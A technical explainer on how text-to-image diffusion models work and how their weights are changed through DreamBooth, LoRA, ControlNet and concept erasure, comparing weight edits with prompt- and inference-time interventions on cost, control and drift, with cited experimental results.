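# Changing the weights of image generators: DreamBooth, LoRA, ControlNet and concept erasure

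## How a text-to-image model works and where it can be changed

A text-to-image model is a program that produces an image from a written description, called the prompt. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI, and FLUX, from Black Forest Labs. Like any neural network, a text-to-image model has a fixed design, called its architecture, and a large set of learned numbers, called its weights or parameters, which determine what it computes. The first FLUX models have about 12 billion weights. Training sets the weights using an enormous collection of captioned images, and few organisations can afford to train a model from scratch.

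Many people want to adjust a trained model slightly, for example so that it draws one particular dog, follows the pose in a sketch, or stops producing nudity. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs have published the weights of several models, so anyone with suitable hardware can try to do this by changing the weights. The model before such a change is called the base model. A change to its weights applies to every later request, including requests that have nothing to do with dogs, poses or nudity.

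### Making an image out of noise

Most current image generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) showed in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that this procedure could produce high-quality images.

Training runs the process backwards. It takes a real image $x_0$, draws random noise $\epsilon$, and mixes the two:

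$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The step number $t$ runs from 1 to 1,000 in the original work, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a constant that shrinks as $t$ grows. At step 500 of that schedule the image enters the mixture with a factor of about 0.28 and the noise with about 0.96. At step 1,000 practically nothing of the image is left. The network receives the mixture and has one task, to predict the noise in it. For a model that also takes a prompt, the quantity that training tries to make small is

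$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

where

- $\epsilon$ is the noise that training actually added;
- $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$;
- $c$ is the prompt, in a numerical form;
- $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$ is the noise that the network with those weights predicts;
- $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between the two;
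- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training images with their captions, random steps and random noise.

After each batch of examples, the training procedure moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers this loss. The loss does not specify any objects or styles, so the network learns about dogs only because doing so helps it predict the noise in pictures of dogs. The network has no labelled entry for "dog" that someone could later delete.

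To generate an image, the program begins with pure noise and repeats one update:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

At each step, the sampler uses the model to predict the noise, subtracts a fraction of it, rescales the result, and adds a small amount of fresh noise $z$. The schedule sets the constants $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$. Ho and colleagues used a thousand steps. Newer models need far fewer, by default 28 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 50 for FLUX Dev, but every step uses the same weights, so a changed weight can affect an image dozens of times.

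Doing all this on full-size pixels takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained a separate network to compress an image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and to decode it with little visible loss. Diffusion then takes place on the latent, and the decoder turns the final latent into a picture. Stable Diffusion grew out of this work, and its first versions compress a 512 × 512 pixel image to a 64 × 64 grid.

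### How the prompt gets in

A text encoder, itself a trained network, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. In the design of Rombach and colleagues these reach the image through cross-attention layers, which compute

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the image in progress, one per location. The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the prompt, one of each per token. For each location, the model compares the query with all the keys, and the softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. The location then receives a blend of the values in those proportions. The number $d$ is the length of the lists and is used only to keep the scores in a reasonable range. A part of the image that is turning into fur might receive mostly the value for "dog".

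Two weight matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, convert the encoded text into keys and values. Because they act only on text, they are a good place to change what one word does. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), an erasure method, recalculates these matrices so that a chosen phrase produces different keys and values, while those of other phrases change as little as possible.

### Classifier-free guidance

Nearly every image generator adds one more device, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they discard the prompt at random for some of the examples and put an empty one, $\varnothing$, in its place. The same network thereby learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. At each generation step it makes both predictions, and the program combines them:

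$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

The number $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s=0$ the prompt has no effect, at $s=1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and above 1 the result moves past that prediction, further from the unprompted one. (Ho and Salimans write the same formula as $(1+w)$ times the prompted prediction minus $w$ times the unprompted one, so their $w$ is $s-1$.) For example, if the unprompted prediction for one number in the latent is 0.2 and the prompted one is 0.3, a scale of 3.5, which is a common default, gives 0.55. A higher scale makes individual images better and the set of images less varied.

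Guidance matters for weight editing because the bracketed difference amounts to the model's own direction for a concept. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), an early erasure method that many later ones build on, reverses its sign. As Ziv and Sharif (2026) set it out in *Haste Makes Waste?*, ESD trains the edited model to output, when the prompt names the unwanted concept,

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

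where $\theta^*$ are the frozen weights of the base model and $\eta$ sets the strength. In the example above, with $\eta=1$, the target is 0.1. The method needs the name of the concept and no pictures of it.

At a guidance scale of 3.5, the unprompted prediction contributes to every prompted image with a factor of −2.5. A weight change that unintentionally shifts this prediction can therefore affect images for any prompt.

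### From U-Nets to flow-matching transformers

Researchers developed most of the well-known editing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.x, whose noise-predicting network is a U-Net. The U-Net has twelve encoder blocks that shrink the grid from 64 × 64 to 8 × 8, a middle block, and twelve decoder blocks that enlarge it again, with direct links from each encoder level to the matching decoder level (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023, *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*). CLIP encodes the text, which enters the U-Net through cross-attention.

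FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use flow matching, with a straight line between the image $x_0$ and the noise $\epsilon$, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$, where $t$ now runs from 0 to 1. The network predicts the velocity along that line, $\epsilon - x_0$, and generation follows it from noise back to image. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) compared 61 training formulas in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*. The plain straight-line version ranked below a classic noise-predicting one, and ranked first only after they concentrated training on the middle of the path, where prediction is hardest.

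A transformer, the type of network behind language models, has also replaced the U-Net. It cuts the latent into small patches, treats each patch as a token, and joins the image and text tokens into one sequence. A single attention operation then runs over the whole sequence, so text and image influence each other. In FLUX.1, according to *ReFlex* (2025), the first 19 layers keep separate weights for text and image tokens, and the remaining 38 use one set for both.

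An edit designed for the U-Net may not work well here. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, point out that there is no separate cross-attention layer to edit. In the 38 shared layers, the same matrix produces keys for words and for image patches, so changing it for one changes it for the other. FLUX also uses a different text encoder, T5, which suits whole sentences better than single words. When Fan and colleagues looked up the words closest to "nude" in T5's vocabulary, they got "lean", "deer" and "girl", which is useless for a method that picks related or unrelated concepts by similarity. Guidance can also differ between models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large still makes two predictions and combines them, whereas FLUX Dev takes the guidance scale as an extra input and approximates the combined result in one pass. With FLUX Dev, a method that needs the difference between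 the two predictions therefore has to extract it from a network with guidance already built in.

How serious are these obstacles? *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) excludes ESD from its FLUX experiments as incompatible, on the ground that ESD works on predicted noise and FLUX predicts velocity. That seems too strong. On the straight path the noise equals $x_t + (1-t)$ times the velocity, so either prediction yields the other, and both Fan and colleagues and Ziv and Sharif simply write the ESD formula with velocities in it. Ziv and Sharif then measured how often models still produced nudity on 1,000 explicit prompts, as judged by an automatic detector, NudeNet:

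| Erasure method | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | FLUX Dev |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 25.6% |
| ESD, adapted | 8.2% | 5.7% |
| EraseAnything | 14.8% | 8.2% |
| UCE, adapted | 18.5% | 21.1% |

The adapted ESD beat EraseAnything, the forerunner of *EraseAnything++*, even though EraseAnything was made specifically for flow-matching models. Ziv and Sharif had searched for good settings of ESD and UCE on each model, which probably explains part of ESD's lead. A second, more easily triggered detector still flagged 33% of the FLUX Dev images after ESD, down from 61%, so even the best result falls some way short of removal. UCE did worst. It had no cross-attention matrices to recalculate, so its adapted form edits the layers where the text first enters the transformer, and this did little to reduce nudity on FLUX Dev. *Double Projections* does report success with such edits on FLUX for simple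 objects like a cassette player, so the type of concept may matter as much as the architecture.

The components that edits target keep changing. FLUX.2, which Black Forest Labs (2025) released in November 2025, couples its transformer with a 24-billion-parameter language model that also handles images, so an edit tuned to the quirks of T5 would have to be redone.

### Four places to intervene

Changing the weights is one of several ways to get different images from a model. *Where Should Knowledge Enter?* (Prasad, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods by the part of the update formula they modify.

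An intervention can change the prompt $c$ before generation or the picture after it, as a safety filter does when it blocks finished explicit images. Prasad and colleagues call this the surface layer. An intervention can also replace the update rule, which they call the trajectory layer. Guidance does this by replacing the plain noise prediction with a weighted combination at every step. At the latent layer, an intervention changes the intermediate state $x_t$ but keeps the update rule. SDEdit, for example, adds noise to a user's rough drawing, uses the result in place of the usual random start, and lets the unmodified model finish the image. These three are inference-time interventions. A parametric intervention changes the weights $\theta$ or adds new parts to the architecture before anyone uses the model.

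The categories overlap more than the formula suggests. *SHIFT* (2026), for instance, steers the hidden states inside FLUX's transformer blocks during generation. This alters an intermediate quantity, but the effect is a different prediction at that step, so it could count as a change to either the state or the update rule. Prasad and colleagues accept such mixtures and list a few. Changes to the weights are clearly distinct because they are made before the user enters a prompt and remain after the image is finished.

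The most common way to change the weights is fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model on a small, specific dataset. It starts from the base model's weights instead of random ones and often uses the same noise-prediction loss. Zhang and colleagues note that the largest datasets for specialised tasks such as recognising human poses hold around 100,000 images, about 50,000 times fewer than the collection used to train Stable Diffusion. Fine-tuning is attractive because it needs little data, but training on so few images can cause overfitting, in which the model reproduces the new examples too closely. It can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses abilities it had before, because the loss does not penalise forgetting what the new data leaves out. One remedy is to freeze the base model and train only a small added module, called an adapter.

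Four kinds of weight change have become standard. DreamBooth fine-tunes the denoising network on a few pictures of one subject, such as a particular dog, so that prompts can place that subject in new scenes. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices whose products are added to them. ControlNet also freezes the base model and attaches a trainable copy of part of it, which lets the model take an extra image as input, such as an outline, a depth map or a pose. Concept erasure changes the weights, by fine-tuning or direct calculation, so that the model no longer produces a target concept, which can be an object, person, style or kind of content.

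## Deciding whether to change the weights

Someone who wants fewer explicit images from a model can erase nudity from its weights, or leave the weights alone and intervene at one of the other three layers. Prasad and colleagues rate all four on five scales:

| Layer | Controllability | Interpretability | Persistence | Cost | Failure scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Low | High | Transient | Low | Prompt-level |
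| Trajectory | High | Low | Transient | Moderate | Structural |
| Latent | High | Low | Transient | Moderate | Structural |
| Parametric | Low | Low | Permanent | High | Distributional |

Controllability is how precisely someone can target a specific requirement, and interpretability is whether they can directly inspect the intervention and its effect. Failure scope is the type of fault that the layer can correct. Prompt-level faults come from missing or ambiguous wording, and structural faults include objects in the wrong position. Distributional faults are systematic biases and concepts the model has not learned.

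By these ratings, a weight change is hard to target, hard to inspect, expensive and permanent, so it makes sense only for a fault that nothing else can correct. Prasad and colleagues call the ratings analytical, meaning that they derived them from the definitions of the layers rather than measuring them. Several look doubtful when compared with other researchers' measurements.

### An experiment without a weight change

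Prasad and colleagues did run an experiment, but they left out the parametric layer because it would have required retraining. The task was to keep hateful content out of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, a larger model in the same family. They built a knowledge graph with about 10,000 text entries and 1,000 image prototypes, which links slurs and hateful imagery to neutral counterparts, and used it at three points:

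- Before generation, a program looks for hateful wording in the prompt and replaces it with neutral terms.
- Near the end of generation, the program decodes a preview and compares it with the hateful prototypes. If the match is too close, it goes back to an earlier step, blends in a neutral latent and continues with a neutral prompt.
- After generation, it divides the picture into a 7 × 7 grid and repaints the squares that look more hateful than safe.

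The evaluation used 25,000 prompts with four images each, and a safety classifier flagged the hateful images. On SDXL, the toxic share fell from 0.31 with no intervention to 0.17 with prompt rewriting, 0.11 with the check during generation added, and 0.09 with all three interventions. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it fell from 0.28 to 0.08. SLD, an existing method that steers generation away from unsafe content, reached 0.18 on SDXL, about the same as prompt rewriting alone.

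They conclude that each added layer catches failures that the earlier ones cannot. The design does not quite show this, because they added the layers in one fixed order and prompt rewriting was the only layer they tested by itself. The final check might have caught many of the images that the check during generation repaired. For anyone deciding whether to change the weights, the bigger gap is the lack of a fine-tuned model for comparison. The result shows how much can be achieved on this task without changing the weights, but a rate of 0.09 still means about one hateful image in eleven.

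### Two meanings of "distributional"

In the table, "distributional" describes the faults a weight change can correct. A reader could easily take it to describe the faults a weight change causes, which is also partly true.

With weights $\theta$, a model produces the image $x$ for the prompt $c$ with probability $p_\theta(x\mid c)$. A local fault concerns one request, as when someone asks for a cup to the left of a plate and gets it on the right. A distributional fault concerns the probabilities across all prompts. If a share $p(c)$ of requests use the prompt $c$, the model's output distribution is

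$$p_\theta(x)=\sum_c p(c)\,p_\theta(x\mid c)$$

Suppose 90 of every 100 pictures generated for "a doctor" show a man. Each picture fits the prompt, so someone who checks them one at a time won't find the fault.

A weight change replaces $\theta$ with new weights $\theta'$ in every term of that sum. This is why it can correct a distributional fault, and also why it can introduce one. For a prompt $c$ that has nothing to do with the purpose of the change, the drift is the distance $D$, by whatever measure one chooses, between the new probabilities and the old:

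$$D\big(p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid c),\;p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

Ordinary fine-tuning can change the images a model produces for any prompt. Training on one dog, for example, can alter the other dogs that the model draws. A rule that rewrites prompts containing a slur has no effect on other prompts, which still give exactly the same image from the same starting noise. Even a badly written rule therefore does damage only where it applies. Inference-time methods lose this advantage if they act on every request. For example, raising the guidance scale for all users of a service makes their images less varied.

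Prasad and colleagues make only the claim about correction, and they make it strongly: biases and missing concepts are faults "that no inference-time intervention can address". For biases this seems wrong. Let a service apply a rule $g$ to every prompt before the model receives it. The output distribution of the service is then

$$q(x)=\sum_c p(c)\,p_\theta(x\mid g(c))$$

Rewriting prompts with $g$ changes the distribution of images without changing the weights. If $g$ adds "male" or "female" with equal chance whenever a prompt mentions a doctor without a gender, and the model follows the added word, the share of men among the generated doctors falls from 90% to about 50%.

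Prasad and colleagues' own experiment also supports this. The share of toxic images, which is a property of the output distribution, fell by 71% on SDXL with the weights frozen. In their view, hateful prompts were not the only cause of these images. They attribute the 17% that remained after prompt rewriting to the pretrained weights, which they believe produce hateful motifs even from clean prompts. The two later layers removed almost half of those remaining images.

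Hateful content is a different problem from the balance of men and women, and a study of music generation is closer to the latter. Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, shifted the voice in generated songs towards female or male without changing the generator's weights. They measured how well this worked on individual tracks, but did not try to correct the proportions across a whole service.

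The claim is nearly right for concepts the model lacks. Prompt rewriting can only choose among the distributions $p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)$ that the model already has. If no prompt makes the model draw a particular dog, no mixture of prompts will. SDEdit can bring in outside information, but someone has to supply an input picture for every generated image, and the model fills in the details from what it learned before.

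A rule also works only on requests that pass through it. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls external modules and sampling interventions fragile in open-source settings. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without these safeguards.

### What a weight change costs

Training times range from seconds to days. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, taught Stable Diffusion a new subject from three to five photographs in about 1,000 training steps, which took five minutes on one A100, a data-centre GPU. Li and colleagues erased 100 concepts in five seconds with SPEED, which calculates the new weights directly. They claim this is 350 times faster than competitive methods, which would therefore take about half an hour.

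ControlNet takes much longer to train. Zhang and colleagues found that each training step takes 34% more time and 23% more memory with ControlNet than when training Stable Diffusion without it. Those percentages are relative to another kind of training, so they don't show how much time or hardware someone would need who would otherwise leave the model alone. Their depth-map model is a better guide, having taken 200,000 images and five days on a single RTX 3090 Ti, a gaming card. That is still little compared with the more than 12 million images and thousands of GPU hours used for Stability AI's own depth-map model. Twelve people who tried to tell the two models' images apart did hardly better than chance, with an average precision of 0.52.

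The Stable Diffusion versions in these tests have denoising networks of roughly a billion weights. FLUX.1 Dev is more than ten times as large, but it can still be fine-tuned on a single GPU by training only a LoRA. Hugging Face's *(LoRA) Fine-Tuning FLUX.1-dev on Consumer Hardware* (2025) describes how to keep peak memory under about 10 GB by storing the frozen weights at reduced precision. NVIDIA's *Fine-tune FLUX.1-dev 12B model using Dreambooth LoRA for custom image generation* gives a training time of one to two hours on a DGX Spark, a small computer with 128 GB of memory. Training a LoRA for the smaller version of FLUX.2 [klein], which has 4 billion weights, takes about an hour on an RTX 4090, or roughly $0.50 of rented GPU time, according to Batifol (2026), in *Fine-tune FLUX.2 [klein] with a LoRA under 60 minutes*. NVIDIA sells the hardware and Batifol writes for Black Forest Labs,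 so these figures are probably favourable, but even several times as much would be a modest cost for a company.

Training a network to produce the weight change can also save time. In *HyperErase*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran ESD on 14 concepts, saved 50 versions of the resulting adapter for each, and trained a second network to predict such adapters from prompts. This network outputs an adapter for a new prompt in one pass. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a detector found 621 exposed body parts in images from the base model, 357 after ordinary ESD and 359 with the predicted adapters. The method saves time only after the 14 ESD runs and the training of the second network, and Sun and colleagues don't report how long that training took. HyperErase also fits poorly into the four layers, because it changes the weights separately for each prompt at the moment of the request, so its effect is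 hardly "permanent".

The quoted times leave out much of the work. DreamBooth, for example, also uses about 1,000 generated pictures of ordinary dogs, if the subject is a dog, to keep the model from forgetting what other dogs look like. At 50 steps per picture and two predictions per step, generating them takes 100,000 runs of the network, compared with 1,000 training steps, so the five minutes probably do not include it. Data can be a bigger obstacle than computing time when a method needs 200,000 images with matching depth maps rather than five photographs of a dog.

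The number of changes also matters. Training a hundred DreamBooth subjects at five minutes each takes over eight hours, which is tolerable, but erasures can also interfere with one another. Sun and colleagues measured this with FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images (lower is better). The base model scored 17.8. It scored between 17 and 21 after ESD had erased a single concept, and 22.6 after one joint run for all 14 concepts. When they erased the 14 one after another, the score exceeded 100 in every order they tried. The detector then found almost no nudity, but only because the model had nearly lost the ability to produce proper images.

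Adding concepts to HyperErase causes a similar problem. When Sun and colleagues trained its network on one concept at a time, starting with nudity, it lost its ability to erase the early ones. By the end of training, images made with its nudity adapter contained 666 exposed body parts, more than the base model's images did. Someone who wants to add a fifteenth concept may therefore have to retrain the network on all fifteen.

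Testing probably takes more compute than any of the small changes. To check one version of a model for nudity and general quality, Sun and colleagues generated 4,703 images from a standard set of risky prompts and 10,000 from ordinary captions. At 50 steps per image and two predictions per step, that is about 1.5 million runs of the network. A training step takes a few times as much compute as a run, but DreamBooth needs only 1,000 steps. Inference-time methods need tests too, and Prasad and colleagues generated 100,000 images per configuration. But if a rule acts only on certain prompts, testers can identify those prompts from the text alone and generate images only for them.

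Changing the weights can also become the cheaper option over time. An edited model usually needs no more computation per image than the base model, while an inference-time method runs again at each request. In the experiment on hateful images, when a preview fails the check, generation returns from 90% of the way to 30%, so that picture takes about 1.6 times the usual number of steps. A service with many such requests could soon recover the half a dollar spent on training. ControlNet and thorough testing are expensive, but training a small adapter no longer is.

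### How well one can control the result

The low rating for controllability seems to conflict with ControlNet, which people use to control the layout of an image. Zhang and colleagues asked 12 people to rank the results of five methods on 20 hand-drawn sketches, with 5 as the best rank. ControlNet averaged 4.28 for faithfulness to the sketch and 4.22 for image quality. Sketch-Guided Diffusion, which steers the denoising process towards the sketch, averaged 3.28 for faithfulness and 2.52 for quality at a high guidance setting.

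The rating makes more sense for fine adjustment, for instance when someone has trained a painting style into a model and wants slightly less of it. Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, compared LoRA with a module that acts on activations, the intermediate numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. Their module leaves Stable Diffusion 1.5 frozen and adds this term at nine of its blocks:

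$$\Delta = s\,f(t)\,\big(\gamma(v)\odot\tilde h+\beta(v)\big)$$

where

- $\tilde h$ stands for the block's activations, rescaled to a standard range;
- $v$ is a short code, 16 numbers by default, which a small trained network computes from the prompt;
- $\gamma(v)$ and $\beta(v)$ scale and shift the activations, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry;
- $f(t)$ grows from near 0 to near 1 during generation, so that the module acts mainly on the late steps, which affect texture more than layout;
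- $s$ is the strength, which the user sets. At $s=0$ the base model behaves exactly as before.

Wu and Summa trained this module and a LoRA of similar size on the same Art Nouveau pictures for 5,000 steps. They then varied the strength of each, and used CLIP to measure how similar an image stayed to its unstyled version and how much closer it came to Art Nouveau. At settings that preserved the content about equally, steering added more style:

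| Content similarity (steering / LoRA) | Style gain, steering | Style gain, LoRA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.974 / 0.972 | 0.0125 | 0.0094 | +33% |
| 0.931 / 0.930 | 0.0240 | 0.0170 | +41% |
| 0.867 / 0.877 | 0.0449 | 0.0249 | +80% |

The last row overstates the gap, since the steered images there also kept less of the original content. But LoRA was also less predictable. Its content similarity dropped sharply as strength went from 0.75 to 1, and at 1.5 the style gain no longer rose steadily with strength. With steering, the style gain rose with strength across the whole range in all four styles that Wu and Summa tried. They tested only artistic style, evaluated their own method and used no human judges. The steering module also needed training on about 250 images per style and adds new parts to the network before use, so it too counts as a parametric intervention under Prasad and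 colleagues' definition. Wu and Summa's experiment therefore shows that one kind of adapter is easier to adjust than another, but it provides little evidence about weight changes in general.

Staniszewski and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, though on music. They tested nine concepts, among them tempo, piano and female vocals, on a generator called Ace-Step. Concept Sliders, the weight-based method, trains a LoRA for each concept and lets the user scale it up or down. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) needs no training. It averages the activations for prompts with the concept, subtracts the average for prompts without it, and adds the difference during generation. A third method uses a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that splits activations into many separate features, and adds only the features that go with the concept. A method scores well if it moves a track far towards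 the concept while the rest of the track changes little. Two audio models, MuQ and CLAP, judge the match with the concept:

| Method | Score with MuQ | Score with CLAP |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders, all layers | 0.086 | 0.067 |
| CAA, all layers | 0.075 | 0.046 |
| CAA, two layers | 0.104 | 0.065 |
| Sparse autoencoder, two layers | 0.118 | 0.070 |

When both methods were applied to all layers, the weight-based sliders beat CAA. CAA scored higher only after Staniszewski and colleagues confined it to the two of 24 cross-attention layers that carry most of the musical concepts, and its lead as measured by CLAP is well within the margins of error. The same restriction lowered the sliders' scores by 21% and 25%. In a listening test with 32 people, localised CAA received the best ratings for adding a concept seamlessly, but the test left out Concept Sliders. Images may be harder to steer in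 this way, because earlier studies of image generators found that different layers carry different kinds of concept.

The low rating for controllability does not fit all weight changes. ControlNet gives precise control over layout and sliders let users adjust the strength of an effect, though an ordinary LoRA can produce unwanted results at high strength. The low rating for interpretability is easier to accept, because anyone can read a list of replaced words, but it is hard to tell what a changed matrix does without generating images. Weight changes are also not always "permanent", since the owner can return to a saved copy of the base model or remove an adapter, and later training can bring back an erased concept.

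### A decision procedure

1. Try to get the result from the base model with a better prompt. If some wording works reliably, the model already has the ability, and a rule that rewrites prompts may be enough. This applies to many biases too.
2. If no wording works, find out what is missing. A particular subject or a new kind of input, such as a pose, usually calls for training, unless users can supply a reference picture for every image.
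3. Consider who will run the model. A company that hosts it can put rules and filters around it. If the company publishes the weights, users can leave those out, and a weight change becomes more attractive, although users can try to undo that as well.
4. If a weight change still looks right, list every subject or concept it has to cover and plan for them together, because changes that work separately can ruin a model in sequence.
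5. Start with an adapter where possible, and keep a copy of the base model in any case. If users will want more or less of the effect, test the whole range of strengths.
6. Before training, generate images for a few thousand unrelated prompts with fixed starting noise, and decide how much drift is acceptable. Afterwards, run the same prompts with the same noise on the changed model and compare.

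## Teaching a model a new subject with DreamBooth

Even a very detailed prompt rarely makes a base model draw one particular object. Ruiz and colleagues tried to get Google's Imagen and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 to draw a specific yellow alarm clock with an extra, large yellow 3 on its white face, revising their description several times. Both models produced yellow retro alarm clocks but had trouble with the extra 3. DreamBooth solves this by fine-tuning the model to connect a new word, written [V] here, with the subject. The prompt "a [V] clock in the jungle" then produces an image of that clock in a jungle.

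### Photographs and labels

The three to five photographs can be casual snapshots. In the *Supplementary Material for DreamBooth*, Ruiz and colleagues trained models of a corgi and a backpack on one to five photographs each. Two were enough for the corgi, a kind of dog the base model already generates well, while the backpack needed at least three. For both subjects, the likeness was best with four photographs and slightly worse with five.

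Every photograph gets the same caption, "a [identifier] [class noun]", for example "a [V] dog". The class noun links the subject to what the model has already learned about that class, so DreamBooth can show a cat from behind after training only on pictures of its front. A wrong noun can give the subject features of the wrong class. When Ruiz and colleagues labelled a backpack as a "can", some of the generated backpacks were cylindrical.

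The identifier should mean as little as possible to the model before training. An ordinary word such as "special" already has a meaning, which training would first have to separate from the word. A random string like "xxy5syt00" has a similar problem, because the tokenizer may split it into single letters and digits, which also have strong associations for the model. Ruiz and colleagues therefore searched the tokenizer's vocabulary for rare tokens and converted them back into text. For Imagen, they chose at random among tokens 5,000 to 10,000 that have at most three characters, and found that identifiers of one to three tokens work well. *ShadowPEFT* (2026) uses "sks" with Stable Diffusion.

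### Training without losing the other dogs

Ruiz and colleagues got the best likeness by training all layers of the denoising network, including those that take in the text. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was $5\times10^{-6}$ for Stable Diffusion and $10^{-5}$ for Imagen. Imagen first makes a 64 × 64 pixel image and then enlarges it with two more networks. For most subjects, the researchers also had to fine-tune the first enlarging network, because otherwise it added details that the subject doesn't have.

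If each of the roughly 1,000 steps uses one photograph, the model trains on each photograph in a set of four about 250 times. Ruiz and colleagues found two harmful effects of such training. One is language drift. The captions contain the word "dog" as well as the identifier, so the model also learns to associate "dog" with the user's dog, and eventually the prompt "a dog" produces that dog. The other is reduced diversity, as the model starts to repeat the poses and camera angles of the photographs.

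Their remedy is the prior-preservation loss, where "prior" means what the model knew about the class before fine-tuning. They wrote it for a network that predicts the clean image. For a network that predicts noise, the version that Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Open-World Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, use, it is essentially

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2+\lambda\,\big\|\epsilon'-\epsilon_\theta(x^{\text{pr}}_{t'},t',c^{\text{pr}})\big\|^2\Big]$$

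where

- $x_t$ is a photograph of the subject with the noise $\epsilon$ mixed in, and $c$ is its caption, "a [V] dog";
- $x^{\text{pr}}_{t'}$ is a picture of some other dog, with separate noise $\epsilon'$ and its own step number $t'$;
- $c^{\text{pr}}$ is the caption "a dog";
- $\lambda$ is the weight of the second term, which Ruiz and colleagues set to 1.

(The full version also weights the steps differently.) The first term is the ordinary training loss on the photographs. The second is the same loss on images that the base model generates before fine-tuning, here from the prompt "a dog". This second term trains the network to keep predicting the noise in those images correctly while it learns the new subject. Generating the images avoids the need to collect dog photographs, and they show what "a dog" meant to the base model. Because the term uses only dog images, it offers little direct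 protection for unrelated prompts, such as those for cats or lamps.

### Measuring the likeness

Ruiz and colleagues tested DreamBooth on 21 objects and nine pets. They wrote 25 prompts for objects and 25 for pets, which put the subject in a new place, changed a property such as its colour, or dressed a pet in an outfit. They generated four images per prompt for each of the 30 subjects, giving 3,000 images for each method.

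They scored the images with two trained networks, CLIP and DINO, which convert a picture into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and lower the more they differ. There are three metrics:

- DINO is the average similarity between the DINO embeddings of generated images and those of real photographs of the subject.
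- CLIP-I is the same with CLIP embeddings.
- CLIP-T is the average similarity between a generated image and its prompt, since CLIP can embed text too.

CLIP learned from pictures with captions, so it can miss details that captions rarely mention and may represent two different yellow clocks in much the same way. DINO learned from pictures alone, through a task that encourages it to distinguish individual images, so Ruiz and colleagues prefer it for comparing subjects.

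| Method | DINO | CLIP-I | CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.774 | 0.885 | – |
| DreamBooth on Imagen | 0.696 | 0.812 | 0.306 |
| DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion | 0.668 | 0.803 | 0.305 |
| Textual inversion on Stable Diffusion | 0.569 | 0.780 | 0.255 |

Textual inversion, which Gal and colleagues developed at about the same time, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It adds a new token and uses the photographs to train only that token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. Prompts without the token therefore give exactly the same images as before. But the method can only produce what the frozen model can already draw, and for many subjects that is not a close enough likeness. On Stable Diffusion, DreamBooth's DINO score was about halfway between those of textual inversion and real photographs.

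People also preferred DreamBooth to textual inversion. In a study with 72 participants and 600 pairs of images, the majority chose the DreamBooth image as the better likeness in 68% of cases and the textual inversion image in 22%. The majority also chose the DreamBooth image as the better match with the prompt in 81% of cases and the textual inversion image in 12%. The remaining cases were undecided.

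The metrics are much less reliable for single images. Across the study, the correlation with human preference was 0.32 for DINO and 0.27 for CLIP-I, both weak. A difference of 0.1 in an average over thousands of images is probably meaningful, but DINO is a poor guide for picking the best of four images.

To test the prior-preservation loss, Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned Imagen on 15 of the subjects with and without it:

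| Metric | With the loss | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of other class members to the subject (lower is better) | 0.493 | 0.664 |
| Diversity (higher is better) | 0.391 | 0.371 |
| DINO | 0.684 | 0.712 |
| CLIP-I | 0.815 | 0.828 |
| CLIP-T | 0.308 | 0.306 |

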